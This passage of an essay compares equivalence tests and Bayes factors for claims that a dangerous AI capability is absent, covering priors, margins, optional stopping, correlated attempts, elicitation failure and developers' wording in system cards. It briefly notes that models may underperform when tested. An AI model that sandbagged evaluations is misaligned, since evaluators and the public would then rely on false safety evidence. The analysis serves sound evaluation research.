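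The bias comes from dividing by the prior odds, which are only 1 to 99 under the uniform prior. Beta(1, 99) puts 63% of its weight below the margin, so its prior odds are fairly even. The finding is a strong argument against wide default priors, but a weaker one against Bayes factors whose prior reflects what capable models do. It also suggests requiring more evidence for a claim of absence than for a claim of presence. A regulator has a reason to want this anyway, because the two mistakes have very different consequences.

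### The worst case and the average

If the methods can be made to give the same decisions, the choice between them depends on how the threshold should be set. An equivalence test limits the rate of false claims for every true effect at or beyond the margin. A Bayes factor rule minimises the expected loss, averaged over the analyst's prior for the true effect.

The worst-case error rate is 4.9%, which is the chance that a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% fails all 300 attempts. Averaged over all models above the 1% margin under the Beta(1, 99) prior, the chance is only 1.2%, because most of these models have success rates well above 1% and are much less likely to fail every time.

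Someone who wants to minimise average loss must also say how bad each mistake is. In Campbell and Gustafson's account, if a false claim of absence costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, she should claim absence only if

$$\text{BF}_{01} > k \times \frac{\Pr(\text{present})}{\Pr(\text{absent})}$$

The probabilities are the prior ones. If *k* is 1 and the two hypotheses start out equally plausible, the threshold is 1 and the rule makes as few mistakes as possible. The conventional thresholds of 3 and 10 don't depend on how bad each kind of error is or on the prior odds.

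Suppose that a false alarm means restricting a harmless model, and that a false claim of absence is 100 times as bad. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, the probability of a rate above 1% is 37%, so the Bayes factor for absence must reach 100 × 0.37/0.63, or about 59. After 300 failures it is only 32, so the tester has to make more attempts. If a false claim were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 12, and 300 failures would be enough.

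The formula for an equivalence test doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is, so the regulator has to adjust the permitted error rate. One way is to compare the test with a policy of never claiming absence. That policy does at most the harm of one false alarm per model, whatever the true rate. A test with a 5% error rate can do worse, since a model at the margin would cause the harm of 0.05 × 100, or five, false alarms on average. To avoid this, the error rate must be at most 1/*k*, here 1%. The p-value after 300 failures is 4.9%, so the equivalence test doesn't allow the claim either.

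The next table shows how many attempts without a success each rule requires.

| Cost of a false claim, in false alarms | Equivalence test | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(1, 999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 299 | 302 | 204 | 0 |
| 100 | 459 | 459 | 361 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 688 | 687 | 589 | 0 |

All the rules except the last require more data as the loss from wrongly declaring the capability absent grows. A Beta(1, *b*) prior has the same effect as *b* failures already observed. The uniform prior adds only one, so the Bayesian rule and the equivalence test almost coincide. Beta(1, 99) reduces the number of attempts required by about 98. Under Beta(1, 999), the chance of a rate above 1% is about 1 in 23,000 before any testing, so the rule requires no attempts even for a thousandfold loss.

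Whether the prior justifies running fewer attempts depends on where it came from. If its 99 failures represent real experience with similar models, ignoring them wastes effort. But if they only reflect a company's optimism, the company is getting credit for a third of the test without running it. When the test requires 361 attempts with no successes, a model with a success rate of exactly 1% passes 2.7% of the time. The expected loss for such a model equals that of 2.7 false alarms, which is worse than never claiming absence. The Bayesian accepts this because she expects few models to be so close to the margin. A regulator may face more of them than the prior implies, for example if developers train their models until they only just pass.

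Campbell and Gustafson also note that, in practice, a frequentist keeps the same error rate at every sample size, while a Bayesian lets it vary. With a loss ratio of 20 to 1 and the Beta(1, 99) prior, the Bayesian will claim absence after 204 clean attempts, although a model at the margin has a 13% chance of the same result. At 300 attempts, her error rate at the margin is 4.9%, the same as the equivalence test's. To tell which principle an analyst follows, one would have to see how she handles samples of different sizes.

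### Looking at the data repeatedly

These error rates assume that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance. In the earlier example, continuing from 299 attempts to 473 after one success raises the false-claim rate to 7.6%, and continuing to 628 after a second success raises it to 9.3%. If the tester could keep adding attempts indefinitely, a model exactly at the margin would be certain to pass eventually.

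Bayesians have long claimed that unplanned stopping is not a problem for their methods. The Bayes factor for one success in 473 attempts is the same whether the tester planned to stop there or stopped because she liked the result. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) distinguishes three senses in which a method can handle unplanned stopping: its result does not depend on the stopping rule, the odds it gives remain accurate on average, or its error rates stay under control. The paper concludes that whether Bayes factors can handle unplanned stopping depends on the models, the priors and the purpose of the analysis.

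Simulations in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) support the second sense. In one, the experimenter stops as soon as she has at least 10 observations and the p-value is below 0.1. Even with this rule, which seems designed to produce false positives, the proportion of cases in which each hypothesis was true closely matched the Bayes factor.

The guarantee holds only on average over the prior. Suppose a tester with the Beta(1, 99) prior checks after every attempt and claims absence once the posterior probability of a rate below 1% reaches 95%. She can make the claim after 200 attempts without a success, 374 with one success or 529 with two. If the true rates of the models she tests follow her prior, just under 5% of her claims will be false, however long she continues. But a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 21% chance of passing by attempt 529, and would eventually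 pass if she kept testing indefinitely.

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) makes the same distinction. Only someone whose prior represents her beliefs at least fairly well can claim to fully handle unplanned stopping. People who use default or convenient priors can't claim this, and neither can people who want to know what happens at one fixed true effect. A safety regulator is in the second group because she wants to know how often a model at the margin passes.

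Patra and Jha recommend that researchers who use Bayes factors with repeated looks also simulate the error rates of their design. Another option is to build the Bayes factor as an e-value, which limits its worst-case error rate. If the tester compares a success rate of 0.1% with a rate of exactly 1%, no model at or above 1% has more than a 5% chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 20. She needs 332 attempts to reach that threshold if the model never succeeds, or 587 if it succeeds once. The fixed plans require 299 and 473, so being able to stop at any time requires 33 more attempts with no successes and 114 more with one.

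## Whether equivalence tests escape the dependence on priors

People who distrust Bayes factors often recommend equivalence tests because they need no prior. The argument goes like this:

1. An equivalence test uses no prior.
2. So no choice of prior can change its verdict.
3. The trouble with Bayes factors is that the choice of prior can change theirs.
4. So equivalence tests avoid the trouble.

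A prior can't change the verdict of an equivalence test. If a model fails a dangerous task 300 times out of 300 and the margin is a success rate of 1%, the p-value is 0.049 whatever the tester expected. Her expectations may affect how many attempts she plans, but they don't enter the calculation. However, equivalence tests escape this kind of trouble only if priors are the only input that can cause it.

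### How far a prior can move a Bayes factor

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, argues against using Bayes factors to test a point null. Suppose 50 measurements have an average two standard errors from zero, a significant result (p = 0.046). With a normal prior whose standard deviation is 0.8, BF01 is 0.83, which slightly favours an effect. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it is 1.47, which slightly favours zero. Both values are close enough to 1 to be inconclusive, but BF01 varies more with the prior in larger studies. With 5,000 measurements and a p-value of 0.05, it ranges from 0.62 under a very narrow prior to 20.7 under a wide one.

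To find the prior width at which the evidence changes sides, Lovric sets the Bayes factor to 1. As before, *z* is the observed average in standard errors, and *g* grows with the number of measurements and the width of the prior. The condition is

$$\frac{(1+g)\ln(1+g)}{g} = z^2$$

The left side is close to 1 for a very narrow prior and grows without limit as the prior widens. The equation therefore has one solution if the average is more than one standard error from zero. If the average is closer than that, there is no solution, and the result favours zero under every normal prior centred at zero.

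When companies offer results as evidence of absence, the choice of prior often can't reverse the direction of that evidence. The Active Site trial's main outcome, with a p-value of 0.759, is well within one standard error of no effect, and 300 straight failures favour a rate of zero under any prior. But the prior can still make such evidence almost as weak or as strong as the analyst likes.

Lovric contrasts this with p-values. Statisticians may disagree about what a p-value means, but they all get the same number from the same data and hypothesis. In an equivalence test, though, the margin is part of the hypothesis, so analysts who choose different margins get different p-values from the same 300 failures.

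For counts of rare successes, the equivalence test is about as sensitive to its margin as the point-null Bayes factor is to its prior. After *n* failures in a row,

$$p \approx e^{-n \,\times\, \text{margin}} \qquad \text{BF}_{01} \approx 1 + n \times \text{average rate under the prior}$$

An equivalence test needs no prior, but its result depends on the chosen margin about as much as the Bayes factor depends on the prior's average. The Bayes factor here uses a Beta(1, *b*) prior with a small average. In both formulas, the number the analyst chooses (the margin or the prior's average) matters only through its product with the number of attempts. If she makes it ten times smaller, she needs about ten times as many attempts without a success to reach the same conclusion.

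Two testers with different margins don't contradict each other if one says that the data show a rate below 1% and the other says that they don't show a rate below 0.5%. Both are right. Bayes factors of 301 and 4 for a rate of exactly zero do seem to conflict. A Bayesian can fairly reply that they also answer different questions, since one compares zero with rates averaging 50% and the other with rates averaging 1%, provided both analysts state these alternatives. The equivalence test has the advantage that its claim, "below 1%", already includes the margin it depends on. It loses this advantage if the report says only that the capability is "negligible".

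### Reasons for a margin and reasons for a prior

A margin specifies which effects would matter, while a prior describes which effects to expect if the capability is present. Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues give an example of each in *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests*. In the first, a researcher wants to know whether a computer game speeds up older drivers' reactions. She sets the smallest gain worth having at 0.11 seconds, the time a car at 20 miles per hour takes to travel one metre, without using any information about the game. In the second, a researcher wants to know whether frail older people name fewer animals in a word test. An earlier study found a difference of 1.42 animals, so she uses 1.42 as the scale of her prior, without considering whether a difference of that size matters.

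A prior and an equivalence margin can be wrong in different ways. If ten comparable AI models succeed at a task about 2% of the time, their results discredit a prior centered on 50% but don't show whether a success rate of 1% would be dangerous. A critic of the margin has to argue about harm, such as how many attempts an attacker could make or how much risk the public should accept.

A regulator can set an equivalence margin without knowing anything about the model, and can apply the same margin to every company. Choosing a prior requires knowing what capable models do, and the company usually knows more about that than the regulator. A margin is therefore easier than a prior to set independently of the company, which has an interest in the result. I think this is a better argument for equivalence tests than the absence of a prior.

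In practice, however, the margin and the prior are not fully separate. A margin based on harm depends on a forecast of how many attempts attackers will make. And when nobody knows which effects matter, researchers base the margin on the same information as the prior. In one of the four published studies that Lakens and colleagues reanalyse, the margin is 0.039 and the prior's scale is 0.04, because both come from effect sizes that the study's investigators had reported or discussed.

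### The verdicts on 300 failures side by side

The next table gives the results for the invented example under priors with average success rates of 50%, 1% and 0.1%. The nonlocal row uses Beta(2, *b*) priors with the same three averages.

| Method | Margin | Average 50% | Average 1% | Average 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence test | 1% | passes | passes | passes |
| Equivalence test | 0.5% | fails | fails | fails |
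| BF01, point null | none | 301 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| BF01, point null, nonlocal prior | none | 15,251 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| BF01, interval null | 1% | 1,940 | 32 | 20.4 |
| BF01, interval null | 0.5% | 701 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Kruschke's rule | 1% | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Kruschke's rule | 0.5% | undecided | undecided | accepts |

The equivalence test gives the same answer across each row, as its supporters claim, but its answer changes with the margin. The point-null Bayes factors have no margin and vary enormously with the prior. The interval-null Bayes factors need both a margin and a prior. With a margin of 1%, all three are above 20, so a regulator who required 20 would reach the same verdict under each prior. With a margin of 0.5%, they range from fairly modest to overwhelming evidence.

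Kruschke's rule accepts the null hypothesis if a 95% posterior interval lies inside the margin. It also depends on the prior, but in the opposite direction to the Bayes factors. At 0.5%, it accepts the null hypothesis only under the most optimistic prior, which gives the smallest Bayes factors.

### What happens as the data accumulate

For a point null, even a large amount of data does not make the choice of prior entirely irrelevant, although many people expect it to. Suppose two analysts use the priors Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 99), whose means are 50% and 1%, and the model never succeeds. The table shows how many times smaller the Bayes factor becomes when we switch from the first prior to the second, and roughly how many further failures would bring it back to its old value.

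| Failures so far | Point null: divided by | Further failures needed | Interval null at 1%: divided by | Further failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 29,400 | 61 | 407 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 294,000 | 63 | 412 |
| 30,000 | 99 | 2,940,000 | 63 | 412 |

For both kinds of null hypothesis, the gap between the analysts settles at a constant factor, but the number of further attempts needed to make up for it differs. The point-null Bayes factor grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so making up a factor of 99 takes 99 times as many attempts. With the interval null, each further failure multiplies the Bayes factor by about 1.01, so about 412 more failures make up a factor of 63, whether the test has already run for 3,000 attempts or 30,000.

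The choice of null affects how long the analysts disagree about a verdict. If the regulator requires a Bayes factor of 20, the first analyst needs 19 failures to reach it with the point null, and the second needs 1,881. With the interval null, they need 18 and 256. An analyst with the prior Beta(1, 999) needs 299 with the interval null, the same number as the equivalence test requires.

An example from Patra and Jha shows the same pattern for averages, with the prior having more influence when there are more data. They imagine two trials of a reading app, one with 100 pupils per group and one with 10,000, and choose the results so that both have a p-value of 0.034. In the small trial, widening the prior from 0.2 to 1 standard deviation doubles the Bayes factor for a difference of exactly zero. In the large trial, the same change raises it from 1.5 to about 7.5, a factor of five, which is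 also the ratio of the two prior widths.

The equivalence test does better here because, with more data, fewer disagreements about the margin affect the verdict. In the small trial, the 90% confidence interval for the app's effect reaches 0.53 standard deviations, so someone who sets the margin at 0.2 gets a different verdict from someone who sets it at 0.6. In the large trial, the interval reaches only 0.053, and both get the same verdict. More data still can't show which margin is right.

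### Fifteen null results from cancer biology

In practice, researchers rarely have enough data for these disagreements to fade. The *Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology* set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. According to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, it completed 50 of those experiments, which covered 158 effects. The project treated 15 of the original effects as null results. It counted a repeat of these as successful if neither study found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 met that criterion.

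Pawel and colleagues reanalysed all 15 pairs of studies with both methods. Their equivalence test used a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, which a standard textbook calls liberal. Their Bayes factor used a point null and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2, which puts about 70% of its weight on effects beyond that margin. A pair counted as successful only if both the original study and the repeat passed. Four pairs passed the equivalence test, and one had a BF01 above 3 in both studies.

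Pawel and colleagues conclude that, apart from one large experiment, most of these null results are ambiguous by both methods. But the methods differ on which results are not ambiguous. The only pair to succeed by the Bayes factor narrowly failed the equivalence test, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, and would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

Three of the 15 effects come from the large experiment. With 514 observations in the original study and 1,153 in the repeat, the data were precise enough to exclude an effect of exactly zero, but the effects were well inside the margin. So the Bayes factor counted against the null hypothesis, while the equivalence test supported it. For a safety claim, the equivalence test's result is the relevant one if the margin is sound.

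Pawel and colleagues then varied their inputs:

- With any margin up to 1 standard deviation, fewer than half of the pairs passed the equivalence test. Getting to 11 of 15 took a margin above 2.
- With a prior standard deviation of about 5, half of the pairs reached a Bayes factor of 3. Getting to 11 took a standard deviation of almost 20.

In these data the count was, if anything, more sensitive to the margin than to the prior. Reaching 11 successes required either roughly tripling the margin or making the prior nearly ten times as wide. But a margin of 2 standard deviations is too large to call negligible, and drug trials commonly use the equivalent of about 0.12 or 0.14. With reasonable choices of margin and prior, most of the null results are ambiguous under both methods, which is more useful to know than either count.

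The same reanalysis covers four null results from psychology and experimental philosophy, and the methods' results conflict in all four cases. For three pairs, the Bayes factors gave substantial or strong evidence for a correlation of exactly zero, but the studies were too imprecise to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2. The fourth pair passed the equivalence test, although its replication showed a correlation that was clearly not zero.

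The width of the prior is again part of the explanation. Pawel and colleagues kept a standard deviation of 2, which is extremely wide on a scale for correlations and puts over 60% of the weight on correlations stronger than 0.76. The data easily favour zero over such an alternative. A prior a quarter as wide would have cut the evidence for zero by a factor of up to four.

### Four studies of older people

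Lakens and colleagues tried to set a justified equivalence margin and a justified prior for each of four published studies with a non-significant comparison. Their Bayes factors all use a point null. They are inverted here so that values above 1 favour the null hypothesis.

| Study | Margin | Equivalence test | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and ways of handling emotion | 0.45 standard deviations | fails (p = 0.074) | 7.7 or 2.4, depending on the prior |
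| Age and chronic pain | 0.55 points out of 6 | passes in all three comparisons | 7.8, 4.2 and 2.7 |
| Openness and despair | correlation of 0.14 | fails (p = 0.38) | 0.34 |
| Age, rewards and memory | 0.5 standard deviations | passes (p = 0.026) | 2.3 |

The methods largely agree on the pain study, which had over 2,500 participants. They also agree that the study of openness and despair is inconclusive. Its investigators had treated a correlation of 0.14 as real and one of 0.12 as absent because only the first was statistically significant. Ruling out a correlation of 0.14 when the true value is 0.12 would take more than 10,000 participants.

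In the study of emotions, 32 younger men chose to distract themselves from unpleasant pictures in 34% of trials, and 32 older men did so in 32%. A prior based only on the limits of the scale, which treats even differences of 50 percentage points as quite plausible, gives a Bayes factor of 7.7 for no difference. A prior scaled to the 8-point difference found in an earlier study gives 2.4, which is weak evidence and consistent with the failed equivalence test. Lakens and colleagues prefer the second prior because it compares no difference with an effect that somebody expects. The two methods seem to disagree here only under the first prior, which is hard to defend.

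The memory study is harder to explain away. It tested whether the promise of a reward affects memory differently in younger and older people, and found a difference of exactly zero, the most favourable result possible for the null hypothesis. The result passed the equivalence test, but the Bayes factor was only 2.3.

The methods disagreed because they used different null hypotheses. About two-thirds of the prior's weight was on effects smaller than the margin. These effects were negligible under the equivalence test but part of the alternative under the Bayes factor, and the study was too small to distinguish them from zero. If the analyst takes the range inside the margin as her null hypothesis and keeps the same data, margin and prior, a normal approximation gives a Bayes factor of about 17, and the disagreement disappears. Campbell and Gustafson found much the same in their simulations,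 where methods that tested the same range could be reverse engineered from one another.

Both of the original verdicts on the memory study could have changed with a somewhat different margin or prior. The confidence interval ended at 0.033 and the margin was 0.039, so a margin about 15% smaller would have made the study fail the equivalence test. The prior's scale was 0.04, and a scale above 0.054 would have turned weak evidence for zero into substantial evidence. Readers can't tell this from the verdicts "equivalent" or "inconclusive" alone. More generally, *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) finds that how often the two methods agree depends heavily on the margin and the Bayes factor threshold.

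### What a report should show

Since both methods depend on a choice that the data can't settle, a report should show how the verdict changes with that choice. Pawel and colleagues recommend plotting an equivalence test's p-value against the margin, and a Bayes factor against the width of the prior. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that several guidelines for Bayesian analyses already call for something similar.

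Analysts sometimes skip this step because each new prior means fitting a complicated model again. That paper offers a shortcut. The analyst calculates the Bayes factor for one prior width, then fits one more model that treats the width as unknown and gives it its own distribution. Widths that predicted the data well gain probability in this model and the others lose it, and these changes show how the Bayes factor varies with the width. When two inputs vary, such as the prior's mean and spread, analysts can draw a contour map instead of a curve. *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* (2018) develops this idea and approximates the map when each point takes a lot of computation.

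If there is no room for a plot, the report can state where each verdict changes. Lakens and colleagues do this with what they call a robustness region, the range of prior scales that lead to the same conclusion. For the 300 failures, a few lines are enough:

| Claim | Holds if |
|---|---|
| The success rate is below the margin (5% level) | the margin is at least 0.99% |
| BF01 for a rate of exactly zero is above 3 | the prior's average is above about 0.7% |
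| BF01 for a rate of exactly zero is above 20 | the prior's average is above about 6% |
| BF01 for a rate below 0.5% is above 10 | the prior's average is above about 1% |
| BF01 for a rate below 1% is above 20 | always, for Beta(1, *b*) priors |

A company can still mislead readers by choosing a flattering range of priors. Bayes factors for a rate of exactly zero run from 17 to 301 under priors that average from 5% to 50%, so the evidence looks strong across that whole range. The range should extend at least down to the success rates that people worry about, and it should include any margin derived from the harm. In the earlier example, an attacker with 1,000 attempts and a tolerated risk of 10% led to a margin of about 0.01%. A model exactly at that margin would fail 300 times in a row 97% of the time, so the test can barely distinguish it from a model that never succeeds. A regulator could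 prevent selective reporting by fixing the ranges in advance.

As a further safeguard, Linde and van Ravenzwaaij suggest disclosing the prior so that sceptical readers can substitute their own. In their example, with 100 people per group and a difference of half a standard deviation, the evidence for an effect is 51.6 to 1 with one prior scale and 9.9 to 1 with a scale ten times as wide. For a count of successes, readers need only the number of attempts and successes. Once they know that the model failed all 300 attempts, they can recalculate every number in the table above with whatever margin or prior they find reasonable.

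These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Varying the margin and the prior doesn't test that assumption, and if it is wrong, both methods can overstate the evidence for absence.

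## From test results to a claim about what the model can do

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors both assume that attempts are independent and equally difficult. If that assumption is false, they usually err in the same direction, so their agreement isn't reassuring. Even if it is true, they only support a conclusion about how the model performs under the test conditions. A claim about what the model can do also requires assuming that the test would have brought out the capability if the model had it.

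### Thirty tasks with ten attempts each

Testers seldom have 300 different dangerous tasks. Suppose they have 30 and give each one to the model 10 times. If the model fails one attempt because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will probably fail the other nine attempts at that task for the same reason. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 when attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 when they always have the same outcome.

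Survey statisticians adjust for the correlation ρ by shrinking the sample. With *n* attempts in total and *m* per task, the effective number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 10 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound on the success rate rises from about 1% to about 5%, so the tester can no longer claim a rate below 1%. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the Bayes factor BF01 also falls, from 4.0 to 1.6 for a rate of exactly zero and from 32 to 2.2 for a rate below 1%.

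These figures are approximate. The formula describes how correlation affects the variance of an average, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls it a heuristic when analysts use it for counts. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. Under this model, with a correlation of 0.5 and a low average rate, 10 failures at one task count as about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.9, independent failures. The table applies both methods to 300 attempts without a success.

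| Tasks | Attempts per task | Effective attempts | Upper bound from effective attempts | Upper bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 150 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 19 | 14.3% | 7.4% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave language models the same questions up to 64 times each. They measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts. The lowest value came from a model that solved only 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions, the closest of these cases to a rare dangerous success. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of attempts in the example is 81 and the bound is 3.6%. The paper also shows that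 spreading a fixed number of attempts over more tasks gives a more precise average than repeating each task more often.

A tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because 300 identical outcomes don't vary. She has to estimate it from another model or from easier tasks, and it may be different for the model she is testing.

For the 30 tasks tested, though, the original bound of 0.99% still holds. If the model's average success rate over those tasks is 1%, differences between the tasks only make it less likely to fail every attempt. For example, a model that solves one task 30% of the time and never solves the other 29 has an average of 1%. Its chance of failing all 300 attempts is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, compared with 4.9% if every task had a rate of 1%. The correlation matters when the tester generalises from her 30 tasks to the ones she left out. She nearly always has to do this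 to make a safety claim, because attackers choose their own tasks.

Tasks can also resemble each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, allowed for the shared passages, the standard error tripled, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Repeated ratings from an automatic grader have a similar problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of one answer by the same language model carry only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings, so a tester gains little by asking an unreliable grader again.

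Outsiders can correct for correlation only if the developer reports enough detail. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response worse than a plain refusal. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts are a problem, but can't tell what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

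Someone also has to decide which tasks the claim covers. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs before a statistical tool bounds the true rate. They take this approach from aviation, where a critical system such as flight control is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours. But their tool treats failures as random faults and excludes deliberate attacks, so its bound wouldn't cover someone who searches for a prompt that elicits the capability.

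### When the test cannot show the capability

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools and enough time. It alone can determine whether evaluators conclude that a dangerous capability is absent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in the production of biological weapons, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. But Astra had refused to answer many questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%.

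A score of zero can point to the same kind of problem. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins binds to a target. Astra scored 0%, although its predecessor had scored 7.6% and random guessing would score 20%. It is more likely that the test failed to measure Astra's knowledge than that Astra knew less than a random guesser. OpenAI is retiring this test, partly because some versions of the model could infer the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software.

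Models may also underperform when people test them. More attempts don't help with any of these problems if the cause affects every attempt.

Let *s* be the probability that the test would show nothing even though the capability is present. If it is present, a clean record can arise in two ways. With probability *s*, the test shows nothing however many attempts the tester makes. With probability 1 − *s*, the test works, and the model fails every attempt by chance. Call the probability of that chance run *m*, averaged over the prior under the alternative. Then

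$$\Pr(\text{clean record} \mid \text{present}) = s + (1-s)\,m \;\geq\; s$$

Under the null hypothesis, the probability of a clean record is at most 1. Dividing gives

$$\text{BF}_{01} \leq \frac{1}{s+(1-s)\,m} \leq \frac{1}{s}$$

More attempts make *m* smaller but leave *s* unchanged. The table shows BF01 for a rate of exactly zero with a Beta(1, 99) prior.

| Failures in a row | *s* = 0 | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% |
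|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | 31 | 24 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 304 | 75 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| No limit | no limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If the test has a 10% chance (*s*) of missing the capability when it is present, and absence and presence start out equally plausible, no number of failures can raise the probability of absence above 91%. This cap is the same for every prior on the success rate and every kind of null hypothesis. Against an alternative success rate of exactly 1%, 3,000 failures gave a Bayes factor of 12 trillion, but with *s* at 1% it drops below 100. A regulator who requires a BF01 of at least 20 therefore implicitly requires *s* to be no higher than 5%.

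An equivalence test has no term for *s*. For 300 failures and a margin of 1%, the p-value is 0.049 however good the elicitation was. If *s* is 10%, a model that would succeed 1% of the time with better prompts passes the test with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.049, or about 14%. The test still caps the rate of false claims about performance under its own conditions, but not about the capability. The analyst therefore has to state her doubt alongside the result, for example by reporting a rate below 1% "with these prompts and tools" and how likely she thinks it is that better ones would have succeeded.

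A Bayes factor can at least account for this doubt, but only if the analyst includes it. An ordinary Bayes factor sets *s* to zero, just as the equivalence test does.

Testers can estimate *s* with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on models known to have the capability and counting the detections. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the detection rate. Showing that *s* is small would take many reference models. If the procedure found the capability in 20 out of 20, the 95% upper bound on *s* would still be 13.9%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 detections without a miss. Even then, the new model may respond to the prompts differently from the reference models, so the estimate will remain partly a matter of judgment.

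Skilled red-teamers, who adjust each prompt to the model's last answer, can make *s* smaller. Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial because its prompts depend on each other. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a failed campaign favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. Five failed campaigns would favour it by 59,049 to 1 if they were independent. But if there is a 10% chance that all five teams share a blind spot, the ratio is again capped at 10 to 1.

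### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur's July 2026 preprint asks how much a clean record could prove if elicitation were not a problem. Its subject is the rate at which a model gives harmful responses to test prompts, but the arithmetic also applies to success rates. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between an elevated and an acceptable rate, given a limit on the number of trials. For a clean record of *n* prompts, the factor is

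$$\left(\frac{1-\text{elevated rate}}{1-\text{acceptable rate}}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a clean record on that many prompts gives a Bayes factor of 0.77 for the elevated rate against the acceptable one. It should therefore reduce the odds of the elevated rate by less than a quarter. The Bayes factor in favour of the acceptable rate is 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

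The calculation compares two fixed rates, and the answer depends on which two.

| Acceptable rate | Elevated rate | Evidence for the acceptable rate after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 14 to 1 |
| 0.05% | 1% | 143 to 1 |

The choice can even determine whether a single harmful response favours the higher or the lower rate. One harmful response in 520 favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1 if the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, but it favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1 if they are 0.5% and 1%.

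Kaur concludes that a benchmark run with no harmful responses can certify that common harms are under control, but not that rare ones are. When the acceptable rate of harmful responses is half the elevated rate, shifting the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate takes 458 prompts with no harmful response if the elevated rate is 1%, about 4,600 if it is 0.1% and about 460,000 if it is 0.001%. The largest of the eight benchmarks in the preprint has 2,100 prompts, and Kaur takes 100,000 as the most that anyone could feasibly run.

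This conclusion is more robust than the figure of 0.77. The number of prompts required is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the gap between the two rates, so lowering the acceptable rate from half the elevated rate to zero only halves the number. If the elevated rate is 0.001%, a tester would still need about 230,000 prompts. The limit of 100,000 is easier to dispute, since a computer might run and score far more attempts at some tasks. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons falls below the boundary, because nobody has good figures for that rate.

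### How developers word a claim of absence

When a developer adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a capability, it puts the burden of proof on showing that the capability is absent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that calls for them (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High in its framework for dangerous capabilities. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. By 3 September, it had concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold.

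An equivalence test assigns the burden of proof the same way. But OpenAI said it could not rule out the capability because Astra's early scores were high. To apply the burden of proof consistently, a developer would also have to say "cannot rule out" about a model that failed all 20 attempts in a short test, because an equivalence test can't rule out a capability with so few attempts.

In the biology section of the Astra system card, OpenAI places the burden of proof on showing that the capability is present. It ran four evaluations for the Critical level. Astra didn't cross the threshold in any of them, and OpenAI concluded that the model "does not need to be treated as Critical". Tests too weak to detect the capability would have led to the same conclusion. The card also describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", and a lower bound below the threshold can't show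 that the capability itself is below it.

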